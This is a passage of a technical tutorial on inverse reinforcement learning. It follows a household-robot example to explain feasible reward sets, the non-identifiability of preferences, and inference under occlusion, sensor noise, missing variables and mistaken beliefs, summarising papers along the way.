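Researchers call the set of all reward functions that fit the data the *feasible reward set*. If Ana always chooses perfectly and always takes the hall, the feasible set is every θ of at least 10. The idea was implicit in Ng and Russell's 2000 paper. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) made estimating the set itself the goal in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that the data needed grow at least with the cube of the number of steps in the task and the inverse square of the error allowed. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) objects that the set doesn't distinguish reward functions that almost fit from those that don't fit at all, and proposes a graded measure instead.

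Most algorithms pick one reward function from the set, more or less arbitrarily, and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the action whose worst-case loss over the whole set is smallest:

choose x to minimise max L(r, x), with the maximum over all r in the feasible set

L(r, x) is the robot's loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. When x is a policy, this loss is the *regret*, the reward lost compared with acting on r.

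Suppose the robot knows that θ is between 10 and 150. With its steadier grip, the hall is worth −5 and the carpet −3 − 0.02θ. Its regret is at most 1.8 if it takes the hall (when θ is 10) and at most 1 if it takes the carpet (when θ is 150), so the carpet is the robust choice if it has to settle on one route. A robot that arbitrarily picked θ = 120 from the set would take the hall.

Lazzati and Metelli call the worst-case loss that remains, here 1, the *uninformativeness* of the data for the task. If it is too high, the robot should ask for more evidence before it acts. The method's weakness is that extreme possibilities can decide the outcome. Without the upper limit of 150, the regret of taking the carpet would be unbounded and the robust choice would be the hall, however unlikely a very large θ may be.

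Feasible sets can also allow for mistakes without a noise model. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that the observer has an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best policy. They keep every reward function consistent with all the limits. If Ana takes the hall on eight trips out of ten and loses at most 0.5 per trip on average, θ must be between about 6.9 and 22.5. Her trips over the carpet give an upper bound, which perfect behaviour did not, because a larger θ would push her average loss above 0.5. Adding more people can only shrink the set, and if they vary enough, it can shrink to just the right reward functions even if nobody is close to optimal. Constant reward functions stay in the set unless the observer excludes them separately, since nobody can fall short under a constant reward.

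The robot can't measure how far Ana falls short without knowing her reward function, which it is trying to find, so the limit of 0.5 has to come from another source.

### When the person's rationality is unknown

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens if the observer assumes nothing about how well the person chooses. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. The observer knows the policy π completely and has to split it into a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

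Any reward function will do, because some planner turns it into π. Their policies are deterministic, so let Ana always take the hall with a full cup:

| Planner | Reward function | What this means for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best policy | R | She dislikes stains and avoids them well |
| Picks the worst policy | −R | She loves stains and always fails to make them |
| Ignores the reward | Zero, or anything else | She takes the hall whatever she wants |
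| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |

Observing Ana in more environments doesn't show whether she is rational or anti-rational. If she gets a cup with a lid, the rational Ana who dislikes stains switches to the route across the carpet because it is shorter. The anti-rational Ana, who likes walking and always chooses what she likes least, also switches to that route because it involves less walking.

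A robot can't serve her safely if it can't choose between these explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the robot does, some reward function that fits her behaviour gives it at least half the largest possible regret. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

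### Whether simplicity can decide

Scientists always have more than one theory that fits the data, and they usually prefer the simpler one. The theory that Ana loves stains but fails to get them every time seems absurdly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann test this intuition by measuring the complexity K of a planner and reward function as the length of the shortest computer program that produces both.

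Suppose a planner p and a reward function R together produce the observed policy π. A program that outputs the pair (p, R) can output π with one more instruction, which runs p on R. So K(π), the length of the shortest program for π, is at most K(p, R) plus a small constant. A few more lines also turn a program for π into a program for a planner that ignores its reward and follows π, paired with a reward of zero. The complexity of this pair is therefore within a small constant of the lowest possible for any pair that produces π. The pair (−p, −R) also produces π, where −p does with any reward function what p does with its negative. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two changes of sign, so these two pairs are about equally complex.

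Armstrong and Mindermann's last step is a conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how bad each mistake is. They note, for example, that irrelevant numbers shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a reasonable planner would have to include such details. People also disagree about which choices are irrational. The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument because, if human behaviour really does come from something like a planner and a reward function, the shortest program for π might already contain both.

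But the problem remains even without the conjecture, because the reasonable pair could be simpler than the others by at most a small constant. That constant could still matter, since a prior that halves the probability for every extra bit turns a difference of 20 bits into odds of about a million to one. But the difference would depend on the programming language. Picking the largest value of R and picking the smallest value of −R are nearly the same program, and either one could be shorter. Whether the prior favours Ana loving or hating stains could then depend on how the language writes a minus sign, which has no bearing on her preferences. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either, because the planner that ignores reward runs about as fast as the policy itself.

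### What else the observer can use

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about the reward function or the planner, which observation alone can't supply. People must already share some, since they often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. The Boltzmann model is a strong normative assumption. A much weaker one, that Ana does better than chance by her own standards, is enough to rule out the possibility that she loves stains and always fails to get them. The robot could also learn her planner from tasks with known rewards, such as a game she is trying to win, but it then has to assume that she is trying to win.

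One could also look at how a person decides as well as what she does. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and believe from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. In this situation the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and both lead her to call.

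If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see which version she was. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half. Reading the code would distinguish them only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance. With a human Alice, the observer would have to find whatever plays the same role in her brain and check independently what it represents.

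## When the observer misses part of the behaviour

So far we have assumed that the robot has a complete record of Ana's behaviour. Real records have gaps and errors, even when Ana knows the whole situation and chooses as she usually would. A wardrobe may block the camera for part of her walk, which researchers call *occlusion*. The camera may place her on the wrong side of a doorway, or show where she goes but not how tightly she grips the cup. The record may also omit something that decided her choice, such as whether the cup was full.

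An unrecorded variable is harder to deal with than occlusion, because the robot can identify which steps were occluded, but nothing in the data shows that a variable is missing.

### Counting only what the camera can see

Maximum-entropy inference matches expected feature counts to observed ones. If the robot can see only some of the states, it can restrict both counts to those states. *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Occlusion with Interactions* (Bogert and Doshi, 2014) did this for a robot that watched two patrolling robots through an open door.

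Suppose the household robot's camera covers the hall but not the carpet. A cup appears in the study every morning, so the robot knows that Ana has made ten trips, and it has seen her in the hall on eight of them. The robot sees no carpet steps, and the expected number of visible carpet steps is also zero, whatever θ is. The gradient for the weight on carpet steps is therefore always zero, so a robot that follows the gradient never changes its first guess for that weight.

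The hall still provides information about θ, because a larger θ predicts more trips through it. Bogert and Doshi therefore replaced the gradient with a search that tries different weights and compares the results. For Ana, such a search would settle on a θ of about 17, at which the model predicts that she walks through the hall on 80% of mornings.

The observer needs to know the map, how reliably each action succeeds, and which states it can see, and those states must be the same in every recording. In Bogert and Doshi's test, the observer had to learn the patrollers' routines and then reach a goal without being seen. In trials with physical robots, where it could see about 10% of the floor, its success rate rose to about 60% as it watched for longer. In simulation, after about 350 seconds of watching, it succeeded as often as a robot that already knew the patrollers' policies. By then, it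 failed mostly because the task was difficult.

### Filling in the hidden steps

In *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, Bogert, Lin and colleagues (2016) estimate the missing steps instead of leaving them out. They use expectation-maximisation, a general method that alternates between guessing missing data from the current model and refitting the model to the guesses. Let Y be the part of a trip that the robot saw and Z the part it missed.

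In the E-step, the robot uses its current weights wₜ to work out how likely each way of filling the gap is, and averages the feature counts accordingly:

f̃ₜ = average over all recordings Y of Σ P(Z | Y, wₜ) × f(Y, Z)

In the M-step, it treats these counts as if it had observed them and solves the ordinary maximum-entropy problem:

find wₜ₊₁ such that Σ P(ζ | wₜ₊₁) × f(ζ) = f̃ₜ

It repeats the two steps until the weights stop changing.

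Suppose the robot sees Ana leave the kitchen and arrive in the study, but nothing in between. It times each trip and knows that 80% of carpet trips are quick but only 10% of hall trips are. It records 25 trips, 6 quick and 19 slow. If it starts with θ = 0, it expects her to take the carpet 88% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 0.98 that a quick trip crossed the carpet and 0.62 that a slow one did. The expected number of carpet trips is therefore 17.7, or 71% of the total, and the M-step finds the θ at which she would take the carpet 71% of the time.

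| Round | θ before | Carpet trips according to the E-step | θ after the M-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 71% | 5.6 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 49% | 10.1 |
| 3 | 10.1 | 35% | 13.1 |
| 4 | 13.1 | 28% | 14.8 |
| Limit | 17 | 20% | 17 |

If 20% of her trips cross the carpet, the model predicts that 24% of all trips are quick, which is exactly 6 out of 25.

If the robot couldn't time her, the E-step would return the share of carpet trips that the model already predicted, and θ would stay at its starting value. The method therefore needs the visible part of a trip to contain some clue about the hidden part. It can also get stuck at a local optimum, so in their simulations Bogert and colleagues ran it from ten random starting points and kept the result with the highest entropy. Like the earlier method, it requires the observer to know the transition function, but the gaps can differ from one recording to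 the next.

Their main experiment hid part of the action. A person sorted 24 balls into two bins by colour, handling the balls of soft clay gently and the hard ones normally. Cameras and motion sensors recorded where the hand went but not how hard it gripped. The only clue was time, because a gentle grip is slower on average. A robot arm then sorted balls using the reward function that each method had inferred from one such demonstration:

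| Method | Balls sorted correctly | Dropped | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, ignoring the grip | 23 | 1 | 11 |
| Bogert and Doshi's method | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum entropy, told the grip | 23 | 1 | 0 |

The arm was more likely to drop a ball it held gently (17%, against 11% with a normal grip), but under the inferred reward it still handled the clay gently. The inferred reward wasn't as good as this performance suggests. When Bogert and colleagues included the grip in the algorithm's input, it gave gentle handling a weight of about 0.5 for both colours of clay. Without that information, expectation-maximisation gave 0.37 for one colour and 0.01 for the other. Both reward functions led to the same behaviour on this arm, but a weight of 0.01 might not be enough to produce gentle handling on an arm that drops gently held balls more often.

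### Noisy sensors

A sensor can also give a wrong reading. Suppose the robot can only listen, and its microphone identifies the floor under Ana's feet correctly on 60% of trips. If 20% of her trips cross the carpet, the microphone will report "carpet" on 44% of them (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4). A robot that assumes every report is correct will estimate θ at about 11 instead of 17.

A robot that knows the error rate can correct for it. It needs an observation function O(s, a, o), like the one in a POMDP, except that this one describes the robot's readings of Ana rather than what Ana perceives. The correction works only if the error rate is right. If the robot assumes the microphone is correct 70% of the time, it will estimate the share of carpet trips at 35% and θ at about 13, however long it listens.

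Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues (2012), in *Activity Forecasting*, let training decide how much to trust the sensor. They predicted where pedestrians would walk, using video and a tracking program that gives only a noisy estimate of each person's position. Their model gives a true path s and the tracker's readings u the joint probability

P(s, u) ∝ exp(Σ [w · f(sₜ) + c × log P(uₜ | sₜ)])

The sum runs over time steps, and P(uₜ | sₜ) is a Gaussian (a bell curve) around the true position. With c = 1, the model uses the Gaussian unchanged. Training lowers c if the tracker is imprecise. The observer therefore has to know the general form of the noise but not how reliable the tracker is. But it does need some demonstrated paths to compare with the tracker's output.

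Kitani and colleagues used 92 videos of two outdoor scenes and trained on 80% of them at a time. Their 40 features included how close a person was to grass, pavement or a parked car. The model learned, for example, that people prefer a pavement to a shorter diagonal across a car park. Given a start and a destination, it predicted real paths better than a model that looked only one step ahead and another that relied on how often people had moved in each direction at each spot. But that comparison didn't use the tracker's readings, so it tests the learned preferences and not how the model handles noise.

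Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, combined a noisy sensor with expectation-maximisation. Their observer hid in a room and learned a patrolling robot's routine, using a range finder when the patroller was in view and a microphone when it wasn't. Sound intensity falls with the square of the distance, so the observer can also use changes in loudness to infer which way the patroller is moving. The E-step weights each possible path by how likely it is to produce the recorded sounds.

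With the full method, the observer reached its goal unseen in 7 out of 10 physical runs. It succeeded in 4 out of 10 when it picked the most likely state and action at each moment from the sensor alone, and in 1 out of 10 when it set off at a random time. With so few runs, the difference between 7 and 4 could easily be due to chance, but in simulation the full method also did better as the noise increased. *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (2022) later extended maximum causal entropy inference to noisy observations, also using expectation-maximisation.

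### Adding up every possible past

Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, dropped the alternation between guessing and refitting. They extended Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to recordings with gaps by adding up the probabilities of everything that could have happened in each gap:

P(θ | seen) ∝ P(θ) × Π Σ P(seen, hidden | θ)

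The product runs over recordings and the sum over hidden sequences. If the sensor is noisy, each term in the sum also includes the probability O(s, a, o) of the reading at every step. The robot then picks the θ with the highest posterior probability, which is called the *maximum a posteriori* or MAP estimate. "Marginal" refers to the sum over hidden steps.

When the robot could only time Ana's walks, the probability of a quick trip was 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p), where p is the probability that she takes the carpet under a given θ. With 6 quick trips, 19 slow ones and a uniform prior, the posterior is highest at p = 0.2, which directly gives θ = 17, the value that expectation-maximisation approached over many rounds.

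The robot has to know its sensor's error rates and which steps are hidden. It also has to handle a very large number of possible hidden sequences. Suresh and Doshi search forwards from the last reading before a gap and backwards from the first reading after it, and keep only the possibilities that both searches reach. In the worst case, the computation still grows exponentially with the length of the gap.

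In the main experiment, a robot arm learned to sort onions by watching a person remove blemished ones from a conveyor belt. Its vision system was wrong about 30% of the time, and people walking past the camera hid an average of four states in each of the 12 recordings. The arm then sorted 50 artificial onions. It put 25 in the bin, of which 23 were blemished, and left 7 blemished ones on the belt. When it learned by expectation-maximisation instead, with the same sensor model, it put 26 in the bin, of which 16 were blemished, and left 9 blemished ones on the belt.

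The *precision*, the share of binned onions that were blemished, was therefore 0.92 against 0.62. The *recall*, the share of blemished onions that ended up in the bin, was 0.77 against 0.64. The recall figures are harder to compare because one batch had 30 blemished onions and the other had 25. The new method was also more than ten times as fast on this task, although it was slightly slower on a small test grid.

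### Seeing only the final state

A robot that has just arrived in Ana's house hasn't seen her do anything, but it can see how she has left the place. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, treat this as evidence, because people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves. The probability of finding the house in state s is the total probability of every history τ that ends there:

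P(s | θ) = Σ P(τ | θ)

Suppose the robot finds a clean carpet and knows that Ana has carried coffee to her study on 30 mornings, with a 19% chance of spilling each time she crosses the carpet. At θ = 0, she would cross it on 88% of mornings, and the probability of it still being clean would be 0.004. At θ = 20, she would cross it on 12% of mornings, and that probability would be 0.50. The clean carpet therefore favours θ = 20 over θ = 0 by about 120 to 1.

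Shah and colleagues point out that people easily forget to mention preferences that their surroundings already satisfy, like this one. In small simulated environments, they found that a robot could infer from the initial state both which side effects to avoid and how people want things arranged. Their algorithm builds on maximum causal entropy inference. Jeon and colleagues treat the same evidence as an implicit choice among the states the house could be in. Each state stands for an equal mix of all the histories that could have led to it.

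The inference depends heavily on what the robot assumes about the past. If Ana moved in three days ago, the clean carpet favours θ = 20 by only 1.6 to 1. If a cleaner comes every Friday, the robot may learn almost nothing from the carpet about her mornings. The robot has to know how long people have been acting in the house and what else could have changed the house.

### A variable that nobody recorded

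*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from medicine. Doctors choose between treatments A and B. A is better for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and B is better for everyone else. The doctors measure each patient's blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the dataset doesn't include blood pressure.

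In the data, otherwise identical patients get B 75% of the time and A 25% of the time. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 explains this with a single difference in reward:

P(B) / P(A) = exp(R(B) − R(A)) = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3

R(B) − R(A) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1

The model therefore infers that B is better by about 1.1 for every patient and that the doctors make a mistake a quarter of the time. More data from the same hospital would only strengthen this conclusion. A computer that acted on this reward function would give B to everyone, including the patients who need A.

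The 1.1 isn't an average of the true advantages. Suppose B is better by 1 for patients with normal or high pressure, and A is better by 10 for patients with low pressure. If every patient had to get the same treatment, A would be the right choice, because it is better by 1.75 on average (0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 1). The inferred reward is higher for B because it reflects only how often the doctors chose each treatment.

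The methods for occlusion don't help here because they require the analyst to know what is missing, what values it could take and how it relates to the rest of the record. In the ball-sorting experiment, the researchers knew that the grip was missing and that a gentle grip takes longer, but an analyst with the doctors' data may not know that anything is missing.

### Measuring how much could be missing

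Benac and colleagues ask how large the missing information would have to be if the doctors were in fact choosing well. Their method, *minimum-perturbation inverse reinforcement learning*, gives each trajectory its own small adjustment to a shared reward function r₀:

r(x, a) = r₀(x, a) + Σ κ(x, μₖ) × zₖ,ₐ

Here x is the recorded part of the state. Each κ is a bump that peaks at a point μₖ in the space of recorded states and fades with distance. Each trajectory has its own numbers z, which raise or lower the reward of each action near each bump. The measure of missingness is the sum of the absolute values of z, averaged over trajectories. The height of the bumps is fixed, because otherwise the algorithm could make z arbitrarily small by making the bumps taller.

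The method first sets every z to zero and fits r₀ by ordinary maximum causal entropy inference. In the doctors' case, this gives B its advantage of 1.1. The method then freezes r₀ and looks for small values of z that make the recorded actions look close to optimal. For a patient who got A, the adjustment has to favour A by more than 1.1. Because r₀ is frozen, z only has to account for what the recorded variables couldn't explain.

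Benac and colleagues tested this on simulated navigation, a cancer treatment simulator and records of 1,684 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. In the navigation tasks, the learner saw only positions, while hidden variables determined whether the expert should turn left or right at certain points. In the two medical tasks, the researchers varied how much of the record they hid.

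| Task | Hidden or recorded information | Actions matched in phase 1 | Actions matched in phase 2 | Average size of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | One hidden yes-or-no variable | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two linked turns | One hidden yes-or-no variable | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two separate turns | Two hidden yes-or-no variables | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer simulator | All but one variable recorded | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
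| Cancer simulator | Time and two tissue measurements recorded | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Only time recorded | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All available variables recorded | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive variables recorded | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Only time recorded | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation percentages cover only the places where the expert had to choose a turn. Elsewhere, ordinary inference already matched almost every action.

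The size of z grew with the amount of relevant information that was missing. The adjustment was no larger for two linked turns that depended on one hidden variable than for a single turn, but it was more than twice as large for two separate turns. In intensive care, adding variables that hardly predict treatment left the size almost unchanged, so it doesn't simply reflect the number of missing columns.

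The high percentages in phase 2 are weaker evidence because the method fits each z to the actions in its own trajectory, and a large enough z could encode the entire sequence. A match of 90% therefore doesn't mean that the method could predict how doctors would treat a new patient.

The method measures how much information could be missing but doesn't recover it. In the navigation tasks, the values of z fell into two or four clusters that matched the hidden contexts, so they can show which trajectories belong together. They can also show which parts of the record are most affected. In the cancer simulator, with only time recorded, the largest adjustments fell near months 3, 9 and 22, where ordinary inference did worst. An analyst couldn't tell from z that the missing variable was blood pressure, but could take it as a warning to collect better data or treat the inferred reward with caution.

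Even with every available variable included, the intensive-care records needed an average adjustment of 5.63. The doctors may have used information that never reached the database, such as how a patient looked at the bedside. They may also have disagreed with one another or made mistakes. The method can't separate these explanations because it assumes that the doctors chose almost optimally.

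## When the person acts on incomplete or false beliefs

On Saturday Ana walks to the café on the corner, finds it closed, and goes home without coffee. The robot has seen a notice that the café would be closed, and it knows that a second café, slightly further away, is open. If it assumes that Ana knew this too, it will infer that she didn't want coffee, because otherwise she would have gone to the second café.

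Suppose walking to the corner café lowers her reward by 2, walking to the second café lowers it by 3, and staying at home leaves it unchanged. Coffee is worth either 5 or 0 to her. If she knew the corner café was closed, then at β = 1 she would walk there with probability 0.016 if coffee is worth 5 and 0.114 if it is worth 0. Her trip would then be evidence that she does not want coffee, by about 7 to 1. If she believed the corner café was open, the probabilities would be 0.71 and 0.11, and the same trip would be evidence that she does want coffee, by about 6 to 1.

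To allow for this, the robot can replace the state in the Boltzmann formula with Ana's belief b:

P(a | b, θ) = exp(β × Q_θ(b, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q_θ(b, a′))

Q_θ(b, a) averages over the states she thinks possible and accounts for what she expects to learn later. The robot needs some way to infer her belief b.

### Experts whose beliefs the observer can reconstruct

Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, give the learner a complete POMDP except for the reward function. This includes how the world responds to actions, how reliable the expert's observations are and what the expert believed at the start. The learner also gets either the expert's policy or a record of the expert's actions and observations. From that record, it can use Bayes' rule to compute the expert's belief at every step.

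One test problem is a standard puzzle with two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1. Listening indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door at random is worth −45 on average. After one sound, opening the door more likely to hide the prize is worth −6.5 on average, and after a second sound that agrees with the first, it is worth 6.7. The expert therefore listens until it has heard two more sounds from one door than from the other. An observer who assumed that the expert knew where the tiger was would conclude that it liked listening, because it kept listening when it could have taken a certain prize.

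In an MDP, Ng and Russell required the expert's action in every state to be at least as good as the alternatives. Choi and Kim impose the same condition on beliefs:

Σ b(s) × V(n, s) ≥ Σ b(s) × V_new(s)

Choi and Kim write the expert's policy as a diagram in which each node n names an action and has an arrow for each possible observation, leading to the next node. V(n, s) is the value of following the diagram from node n when the true state is s. V_new(s) is the value of departing from it once, with a different action or a different response to an observation, and following it from then on. The reward function must make V(n, s) ≥ V_new(s) for each such departure. Both sides are linear in the unknown rewards, so a linear program can find a reward function that satisfies all these conditions. Since many do, they prefer one that makes the expert's policy beat the alternatives by a wide margin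 and has few non-zero rewards.

This takes more computation than in an MDP, because a POMDP has infinitely many beliefs and policies. Choi and Kim check only beliefs that the expert reaches and single-step departures from its policy, so their conditions are necessary but don't guarantee that the policy is optimal. The number of departures still grows exponentially with the number of observations, and was about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ in a maze with 20 states and 11 observations. Because of a theorem from POMDP planning, they need to check only departures that change the response to one observation at a time. This left 3,260 departures, and the computation took about six seconds.

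When the learner has only a record of the expert's behaviour, it has to guess a reward function, solve the POMDP for it, compare the result with that behaviour and guess again. Arora and Doshi point out that solving a POMDP exactly is PSPACE-hard, so there is probably no fast general method. Choi and Kim's programs spent about 79% of their time solving POMDPs, and their largest problem took between two and nine hours although it had only 129 states. On that problem, the two better algorithms found reward functions whose best policies earned 84% to 98% of what the expert earned. On the four smaller problems, they matched the expert.

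### When the expert knows more than the learner

Choi and Kim's learner knows everything the expert perceived, but a real learner often knows less. Suppose Ana hangs up a mirror that shows her whether her son's bicycle is in the hall, but the robot's camera is too low to see the mirror. When θ is 20, she takes the hall on the 70% of mornings when it is clear and the carpet on the others, for an average reward of −5.6. If the robot did the job with her reward function and her unsteady grip, it would know only that the bicycle is there 30% of the time, so its best policy would be to try the hall every morning, for an average reward of −6.8.

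The robot now has to turn back on three mornings in ten, which Ana never does. It behaves differently from her even though it has the right reward function. If it instead looked for a reward function that made its own behaviour match hers, it might wrongly learn that she doesn't mind stains, because it can avoid ever turning back only by taking the carpet every day.

Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information*, call this *information asymmetry*. They reduce it by giving the learner a description of the task in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For the robot, the description φ could be "eventually reach the study, and always keep clear of the bicycle". The learner then looks for a policy that solves this problem:

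maximise the policy's causal entropy, subject to

expected feature counts = the expert's average feature counts

Pr(the policy satisfies φ) ≥ λ

The policy can use only what the learner perceives. λ is a chosen threshold, such as 0.95. Requirements that depend on the order of events, such as visiting several places in turn, are hard to write as a reward for each state, but temporal logic can express them.

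The problem is non-convex, so an algorithm may settle on a solution that is only locally best. Djeumou and colleagues replace the problem with a linear approximation around the current solution, solve that, check the result and repeat. Their method handles tens of thousands of states, compared with tens for earlier belief-based methods. The task description φ helped more when there were fewer demonstrations, and policies that remembered earlier observations did better than those that used only the latest one. But someone has to write φ, and a person who forgets to mention the carpet in a reward function may also forget to mention it in φ.

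### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

If the robot can't reconstruct Ana's beliefs, it can treat her starting belief b₀ as another unknown:

P(θ, b₀ | actions) ∝ P(θ) × P(b₀) × Π P(aₜ | bₜ, θ)

Each bₜ is her starting belief updated by what she would have seen along the way. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) use this kind of model in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, and also infer β and how strongly a person gives in to immediate temptation.

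In one example, a person takes a long route to a vegetarian café, past a noodle shop that is closed. He may have wanted noodles without knowing that the shop was closed, been avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route, or chosen at random. The posterior links what he believed to what he wanted. If he was confident that the noodle shop was open, his route suggests that he likes noodles. If he thought it was closed, the route provides no evidence either way.

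Evans and colleagues showed this route to 40 people and asked them to explain it. Another 31 people saw someone walk to a doughnut shop when there was a nearer branch, and some of them said he didn't know about the nearer one. For both routes, the three explanations people gave most often were also the three the model scored highest. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation. The experiment shows that the model's explanations are much like people's, but not that either set is correct, since nobody knew the walker's true preferences. Evans and colleagues call for a standard other than human judgement.

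### Mistaken beliefs about what actions do

Ana may know where everything is and still misjudge what will happen when she acts. Suppose she thinks she spills coffee on one step in a hundred but actually spills on one in ten. If θ is 20, she values the carpet route at −3.4, so she takes it on 83% of mornings. A robot that assumes she knows the true rate will estimate θ at 2, because her choices depend only on θ multiplied by the rate she believes in, and 20 × 0.01 equals 2 × 0.1.

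Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, separate the two by first watching people do tasks with known rewards. They use the soft model of maximum causal entropy, with the person's believed transition function T̂ in place of the true one:

Q(s, a) = Σ T̂(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)]

On the known tasks, R is given and the algorithm looks for the T̂ that makes the person's actions most likely. It then keeps T̂ fixed and infers what the person wants on new tasks. For example, the robot could watch Ana play a game in which each spill loses her a known number of points. It could infer from her choices what spill rate she believes in, then use that rate to estimate θ.

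A single known task isn't enough to identify T̂, because any behaviour makes sense for someone who believes that every action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with the same T̂. They can also limit T̂ to outcomes that are possible in the real environment, which amounts to assuming that the person confuses one action with another.

The researchers tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The known tasks were landings at nine different sites. The physics that best explained the players' actions ran more slowly than the real game. They then used the fitted physics to help the players. For each key press, a program worked out where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action that would bring it closest to that point in the real game.

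With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. Reddy and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the fitted physics is accurate. But the help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would make the game easier for anyone with slow reactions, whatever they believed about the physics.

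Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference in a simulated grid world, not in the Lunar Lander experiment. Ordinary maximum causal entropy inference failed on misguided demonstrations but succeeded once it had the fitted T̂. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than their method.

*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* does estimate everything at once, within a restricted set of models. Here θ includes the subject's rewards and costs, how the subject thinks the world moves, and how noisy the subject thinks its senses are. The log-likelihood of a recording is

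Σ [log π(aₜ | bₜ, θ) + log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, θ)]

The observer sees the states and actions but may not know what the subject sensed. The method fills in the most likely sensation at each step and computes the belief bₜ from that. To avoid planning again for every candidate θ, it first trains a neural network to act well under any θ in the set. It then adjusts θ until the network's actions match the subject's.

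In the test task, a subject steers through a virtual world towards a "firefly" that is visible only briefly, and tries to stop close to it. Suppose she keeps stopping short. She may overestimate her speed, or she may dislike moving. If she thinks each step takes her 1.25 metres when it takes her only 1, she will stop at 80% of the distance to every target. If she dislikes moving, she should reach the near targets and give up on the far ones. Testing a range of distances can therefore distinguish a false belief from a dislike of moving.

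The researchers tested the method on simulated agents whose parameters they knew. It recovered the parameters as accurately as the limited data allowed, and its estimates of the agents' changing beliefs closely matched the agents' actual beliefs. But every simulated agent belonged to the set of models that the method considered, and a real animal or person may not.

### Telling ignorance from indifference

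Suppose now that the corner café is the only one, and Ana stays at home. She may not want coffee, or she may want it and believe that the café is closed. The table gives the probability that she stays at home at β = 1:

| | She believes the café is open | She believes it is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee is worth 5 to her | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Coffee is worth nothing to her | 0.88 | 0.88 |

If the four cases start out equally likely, one morning at home lowers the probability that she wants coffee from 0.50 to 0.35. If her belief never changes, further mornings at home can only lower it towards one third, because she is equally likely to stay home in three of the cases and wants coffee in one of those three.

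The robot could ask her whether the café is open. If she says it is, her staying at home is strong evidence, about 19 to 1, that she doesn't want coffee. If she says it is closed, her staying at home is no evidence about whether she wants coffee.

Changing her information works better. If the robot tells her that the café is open and she believes it, she will go with probability 0.95 if she wants coffee and 0.12 if she doesn't. If the robot initially considered both equally likely, after one morning it can infer odds of about 8 to 1 that she wants coffee if she goes, and about 19 to 1 that she doesn't if she stays at home.

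The robot can infer what she believes from how she responds to a reward it already knows. Suppose a parcel is waiting for her at the café, and the robot knows that she values it at 5. If she still doesn't go, she probably thinks the café is closed. As with asking her, this helps the robot tell whether her earlier mornings at home were evidence about how much she values coffee.

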